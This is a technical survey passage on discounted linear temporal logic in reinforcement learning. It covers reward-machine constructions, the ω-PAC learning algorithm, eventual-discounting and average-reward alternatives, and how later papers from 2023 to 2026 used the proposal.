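The complete machine has 11 states, but four are enough to produce the same rewards for this formula: a start state, a state that waits for q, a state that gives a reward and a state that gives none. The extra states in the automatic construction record values of ζ that no longer matter once the first two labels are known.

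### "Eventually" and "until"

F φ means "φ, or X φ, or X X φ, …", with no last term. The machine for F φ starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and keeps the copies that might still end up with the highest total. For each one, it stores the current state and the scaled distance behind the leader, the copy with the highest total so far. It drops a copy that has fallen behind by 1 or more, for the same reason as before. A copy that starts at step n can have a total of at most λ^n, so the machine stops adding copies once the leader's total has reached λ^n.

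The rule for φ U ψ combines a maximum with minima. For each position at which ψ could come true, the machine keeps a set of copies whose smallest total gives the value for that position. It compares these values to find the largest. Its states therefore contain sets of sets and some bookkeeping for the positions still to come. G needs no separate treatment because G φ is ¬F ¬φ.

A reward machine must have finitely many states, and it is not obvious that these constructions satisfy this, since ζ can be any real number. The proof relies on a property that every machine in the construction shares. Its states form a finite sequence of groups, the machine never returns to a group it has left, and within a group it pays either 0 at every step or 1 − λ at every step. For "or", this leaves two possibilities while both machines remain in their groups:

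- If both machines pay the same amount, each step divides ζ by λ. A nonzero ζ therefore grows until its size reaches 1, while a ζ of exactly 0 stays at 0.
- If the machine for φ pays 1 − λ and the other pays 0, each step divides ζ + 1 by λ, so ζ rises until it reaches 1. In the opposite case, ζ falls to −1 in the same way.

So ζ either stays at 0 or leaves the range between −1 and 1 within a bounded number of steps, taking only finitely many values before it leaves. Leaving can take many steps when λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.99 and equal rewards, for example, a scaled lead of 0.01 takes 459 steps to become decisive.

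For F φ, all copies are tied until one of them receives a reward, so only finitely many different sets of copies can occur before then. After the first reward, the machine stops adding copies within a bounded number of steps. It then has a finite set of copies to compare, which is the same problem as an "or" with several parts. The argument for U is similar.

### The size of the machines

The construction can produce more states than necessary. For F p with λ = 2/3 it produces six, but two are enough for any λ. The two-state machine gives a reward of 0 until p first holds, and 1 − λ at every step from then on. The last of the six states must contain the state of the machine for p that gives a positive reward. The paper's caption lists the zero-reward state there, which is a misprint, since a run in which p holds at the start and then stops holding would receive 5/9 instead of 1.

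The gap widens as λ approaches 1. With λ = 0.99, the machine for F p keeps adding copies for 68 steps after p first holds. Each copy that reads p falls behind the leader by a different amount, so the state records at which of these steps p held again. This gives more than 2^67 reachable states, or about 10^20, although the first p has already settled the value of the formula. Alur and colleagues mention an optimisation that avoids this, in which the machine discards the copy that is further behind when two copies are in the same state. For F p, this leaves 139 states with λ = 0.99 and five with λ = 2/3.

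The paper proves that the machines are finite but gives no bound on their size and reports no implementation. It is therefore unclear how large they become for formulas with several nested operators, even with the optimisation. The doubly exponential bound on automata for ordinary LTL does not apply to these machines, whose size also depends on λ.

### From a reward machine to a policy

The standard way to compute an optimal policy from a reward machine is to combine the machine with the MDP into a product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. When the agent acts, the environment moves according to its probabilities, and the machine reads the label, outputs a reward and moves to its next state. Because the reward depends only on the current state of the product, the product is an ordinary MDP with discounted rewards, and it always has an optimal policy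 that depends only on the current state. In the original MDP, this policy uses the machine's state as its finite memory. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correspondence between product policies and finite-memory policies for rewards averaged over time.

The formula "G p and F ¬p" from the beginning of this section shows what this memory contains. As long as p holds, the machine for G p gives a reward of 1 − λ at each step and the machine for F ¬p gives none. After n steps, the scaled difference between their accumulated discounted rewards is λ^(−n) − 1 in size. With λ = 0.9, this is 0.88 after six steps and 1.09 after seven. The policy can use this difference as the counter it needs, because the difference passes 1 at the step when the agent should leave.

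If the transition probabilities are known, standard planning methods such as policy iteration and linear programming compute an optimal policy for the product. If they are unknown, the learner can build the product as it learns, because the machine depends only on the formula. It acts in the environment, feeds each label to the machine and uses the machine's output as its reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this method as a baseline that works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, the only change is that the learner also tracks the machine's state. An algorithm that is guaranteed to find optimal policies in ordinary MDPs keeps this guarantee in the product.

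PAC algorithms for discounted rewards also apply to the product, which provides a second way to obtain a learning guarantee for uniformly discounted LTL. For F p in an environment with 100 states, the two-state reward machine gives a product with 200 states for every λ and ε. Truncation instead stores label histories, which get longer as ε shrinks.

### What remained open in 2023

Alur and colleagues summarise the position for four ways of stating an objective:

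| Objective | Memory of an optimal policy | Algorithm for an optimal policy in a known MDP | PAC learning in an unknown MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | Finite | Exists | Possible |
| Ordinary LTL | Finite | Exists | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, mixed discount factors allowed | Can be infinite | Open | Possible |
| Uniformly discounted LTL | Finite | Exists | Possible |

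The first theorem also shows that the translation into reward machines cannot extend to all formulas with mixed discount factors. If the formula in its proof had a reward machine, for any discount factor, the product would give an optimal policy with finite memory, but no such policy exists.

The open entry in the table is exact synthesis, which means computing an optimal policy for a known MDP and a formula with mixed discount factors. Alur and colleagues state that it is not known whether this problem is decidable, that is, whether any algorithm can solve every case. The need for infinite memory does not rule out an algorithm, because a policy with an unlimited counter can still have a short description. In the three-state example, the formula for γ narrows the best length of stay after each wait to at most three whole numbers, and a program can compare their values.

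Truncation does not settle the question either. It can approximate the best achievable value as closely as the user likes, but this may not show whether that value reaches an exact threshold. Suppose the user wants to know whether any policy achieves a value of at least 0.5. If the best value is 0.49, a close enough approximation will show that the answer is no. If it is exactly 0.5, every approximation leaves a margin of error that includes values just below 0.5, so the algorithm never reaches a point where it can stop. Almagor and colleagues could decide such thresholds for a system's worst run, but the value of a policy in an MDP is an average over runs, and events arbitrarily far in the future can contribute to it.

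## What later work made of the proposal (2023 to 2026)

Three of the 2023 paper's six authors, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, soon returned to ordinary LTL. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), they accept that the impossibility proofs may motivate discounted versions of the logic, but point out that these have "significantly different semantics" from LTL. Their algorithm, ω-PAC, keeps the ordinary objective and requires the user to supply one more number about the environment.

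The remark is fair, since discounted LTL can rate a policy as near-optimal even when it is certain to fail. Perez and colleagues argue that the number of states and actions does not fully capture the complexity of an MDP's behaviour, so a sample bound may reasonably depend on something else as well. In 2002, Kearns and Singh had already done this for average rewards, using a measure of how fast a policy approaches its long-run average.

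### The ε-recurrence time

Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states, never leaves it, and keeps visiting every state in it. When the MDP is combined with an automaton for the formula, this final set determines whether the run satisfies the formula. The ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of some final set at least twice. If an MDP has several such policies, T is the largest of their values.

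Given T, a learner can assess infinite behaviour from finite runs. For example, it can evaluate a single policy by sampling runs of length T and counting how many end in a final set that satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.05 and a permitted failure probability of p = 0.1, 600 runs are enough to estimate the policy's value to within 0.1.

In the safety example, the final set under the leaking action contains only the unsafe state, so T must be long enough for a leak to occur with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, T is about 3/δ steps, where δ is the leak probability, so T grows without limit as δ approaches 0. The algorithm's guarantee requires the user to know T or an upper bound on it. Because T depends on the transition probabilities, the algorithm does not contradict the impossibility proofs.

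### How ω-PAC learns

The algorithm builds a model of the product of MDP and automaton, and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After k tries, it uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. Until then, the model treats the action as if it led straight to a state where the run is sure to satisfy the formula. The learner repeats three steps:

1. It computes an optimal policy for the current model.
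2. It follows this policy in the real environment for T steps from the start.
3. It updates the counts and the model, and stops once it has tried every action k times in each state that the policy can reach within T steps of the model.

Treating rarely tried actions optimistically makes the learner explore. If the current policy is far from optimal in the real environment, its high value in the model must come from an action that the learner has not tried often enough. The policy then has a substantial chance of trying that action within T steps, and this can happen only a limited number of times before all the counts reach k.

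The threshold is k = ln(2|S||A|/p) / (2(ε/(|S|T))²), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of product states and actions. With this many tries, each estimated probability is very likely to be within ε/(|S|T) of the truth. Over T steps, such errors change the chance of reaching a given final set by at most ε. Runs of the learned model that have not settled after T steps add at most 2ε, so a policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most 3ε. The policy with the highest value in the model is therefore at most 6ε worse than the true optimum. Perez and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns such a policy with probability at least 1 − p.

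They also show that, with probability at least 1 − 2p, the number of learning steps at which the current policy is not 9ε-optimal is at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial in all its parameters, but |S| includes the states of the automaton, and the number of those states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The constants are large. In the two-state safety example with δ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the formula for k requires more than 300 million tries of each action in each state, although 299 tries of the leaking action are enough to reveal a leak with 95% probability.

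If the user knows only the smallest nonzero transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues offer an upper bound on T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This gives about 148,000 for the same safety example, where the true value is about 300. Because k grows with the square of T, using the bound instead of the true value multiplies the number of tries by more than 200,000.

### Experiments with ω-PAC

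Perez and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Mungojerrie and tested it on two small problems. In the first, an agent in a grid has to visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. Its four actions are the diagonal directions. North-east, for example, moves it north or east with probability 0.4 each and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states. For ε = 0.05, T is 19, while the upper bound from p_min would exceed 20 billion.

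With p = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each of the 48 state–action pairs. The program took about 40 minutes on an Intel i7 processor. The theorem guarantees only a value within 0.3 of the optimum, but every run the researchers observed produced an optimal policy.

The second problem is a chain of eight states with two actions. One action moves along the chain, and the other reaches an accepting state with a probability that halves from each state to the next. Perez and colleagues compared the policies from 20 runs at different values of k and found that a small k was usually enough. They conclude that future work could tighten the bounds. The experiments support the theorem and show that its bounds are very conservative, but both problems are tiny, so they provide little evidence about larger environments.

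Both ω-PAC and the 2023 learning algorithm for discounted LTL look only a finite number of steps ahead. In discounted LTL, the user chooses this horizon through λ but has to accept a different objective, whereas in ω-PAC the environment determines the horizon T and the user has to know it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* objects that users rarely know such parameters, and this objection therefore applies to T as well.

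*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) and *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) are among the later papers on guarantees that cite ω-PAC. The 2026 paper extends PAC learning to games and uses a different parameter, the expected conditional distance.

### Eventual discounting and average rewards

Other researchers looked for rewards whose best policy is also best under ordinary LTL. Many methods give a reward of 1 whenever an automaton for the formula visits an accepting state, because a run satisfies the formula exactly when it makes infinitely many such visits. Ordinary discounting can then favour the wrong policy. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) give an example with two actions in *DeepLTL*. The first always leads to a cycle that visits an accepting state every second step. The second leads with probability 0.99 to a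 cycle that visits one every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first action has an expected return of 5.26 and the second 9.9, although only the first is certain to satisfy the formula.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, instead use eventual discounting, which multiplies the reward by γ at each accepting visit and ignores the steps in between. The first action then earns 9 and the second 8.91, so the two are ranked correctly.

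The resulting policy falls short of the best possible satisfaction probability by at most 2 · log(1/γ) · O, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail the formula. For F goal, failing runs make no accepting visits, so O is 0 and the ranking is correct for every γ. For G safe, a run under the leaking action makes about 1/δ accepting visits before it fails. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 when δ = 0.0001 requires a γ of at least 0.9999975, and the learner is not given δ.

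For G safe, eventual discounting is almost the same as discounted LTL. A run that fails after m accepting visits receives a total reward proportional to 1 − γ^m, which has the same form as the value of discounted G.

A third kind of objective averages rewards over time. Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi, Trivedi and colleagues used it in 2022, and Le and colleagues did so later in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. Averaging accepting visits is not enough, because the two actions above would then score 0.5 and 0.99. The translation by Le and colleagues preserves optimality, so a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

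The next table compares the objectives on three earlier examples. All discount factors are 0.9, and a perfect run scores 1. For the average, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every safe step in the first example and at every step after reaching the goal in the other two.

| Objective | G safe: leaking action, δ = 0.0001 | F goal: 50% chance of arriving after one step, otherwise never | F goal: 1% chance of arriving at each step |
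|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discounted LTL | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Eventual discounting | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Average rewards reproduce the values of ordinary LTL in all three cases, and eventual discounting does so for F goal. Both lose the preference for early success, because a run that reaches the goal after a million steps scores the same as one that reaches it after ten. They also lose the sample bound, because on F goal both are equivalent to ordinary reachability, which has no such bound.

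### How other researchers used the 2023 paper

Most papers that cite the discounted-LTL proposal mention it briefly. DeepLTL engages with it most closely. Jackermeier and Abate train a single neural-network policy that can follow LTL formulas it has not seen in training. They want the policy to finish tasks quickly, even if that slightly lowers the probability of satisfying the formula, so they discount every time step instead of using eventual discounting.

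Jackermeier and Abate note that, for F a, maximising DeepLTL's rewards is the same as maximising the value in discounted LTL. The two objectives differ on other formulas. If p holds at every second position and all discount factors are 0.9, discounted LTL gives G F p the value 0.91, while DeepLTL's rewards add up to about half of their maximum because the automaton makes an accepting visit only at every second step. For "G p and F ¬p", the automaton accepts nothing, so every policy earns 0, whereas the best policy in discounted LTL earned 0.478. Jackermeier and Abate leave a fuller comparison and the integration of the 2023 reward machines into their method to future work.

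The DeepLTL experiments offer some evidence that discounted rewards can produce lasting behaviour. On the task F G blue, which requires the agent to reach a blue region and stay there, the DeepLTL policy remained in the region for 563 steps on average, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method. The two methods differ in much more than their rewards, so the gap does not measure the effect of discounting.

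The discount factor also varied widely between environments. It was 0.94 in a grid of letters, where a reward loses half its weight after about 11 steps, and 0.998 for a simulated robot, where this takes about 346 steps. A follow-up, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025), changes how the network represents formulas but keeps the discounted rewards for visits to accepting states.

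*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also gives formulas values between 0 and 1, but it does so because its propositions can be partly true, not because it discounts delay. In a pole-balancing task, for instance, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. The logic covers finite runs. Its reward machines store running minima and maxima in registers, so their size grows only linearly with the formula, whereas the 2023 construction has to encode its comparisons in a finite set of states.

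Adalat and Belardinelli tested these graded rewards in 12 environments. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing up, average task completion over training was 95% with graded rewards and 5% with true-or-false ones. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, the true-or-false rewards did slightly better, with 62% against 59%. Adalat and Belardinelli mention discounted LTL as a possible extension.

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) cites the 2023 paper for its reward machines. Brindise and colleagues group it with methods that first turn a formula into an automaton, and argue that all of these become computationally demanding for complex formulas. That description does not quite fit, since the 2023 construction builds its machines directly from the parts of the formula. But those machines can also become very large, so the concern about size is reasonable. The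 2026 method instead tracks whether each part of a formula is true, false or still undecided as a run unfolds. It uses LTL on finite runs, without discounting.

The 2023 paper appears in the references of a robotics survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) work on a closely related problem in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* but do not cite the paper. They build reward machines for a logic with real-valued signals and explicit time limits, and they meet a similar difficulty with memory. Their machine keeps a list of conditions it still has to check, each with its own clock, and the list can become too long when a formula creates many such conditions at once.

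Later work has therefore made little use of the proposal. Jackermeier and Abate, Adalat and Belardinelli, and Brindise and colleagues refer to the logic or its reward machines, but none implements the construction, applies the PAC theorem or builds on the infinite-memory example. They also do not address exact synthesis with mixed discount factors, the problem that Alur and colleagues listed as open in 2023.
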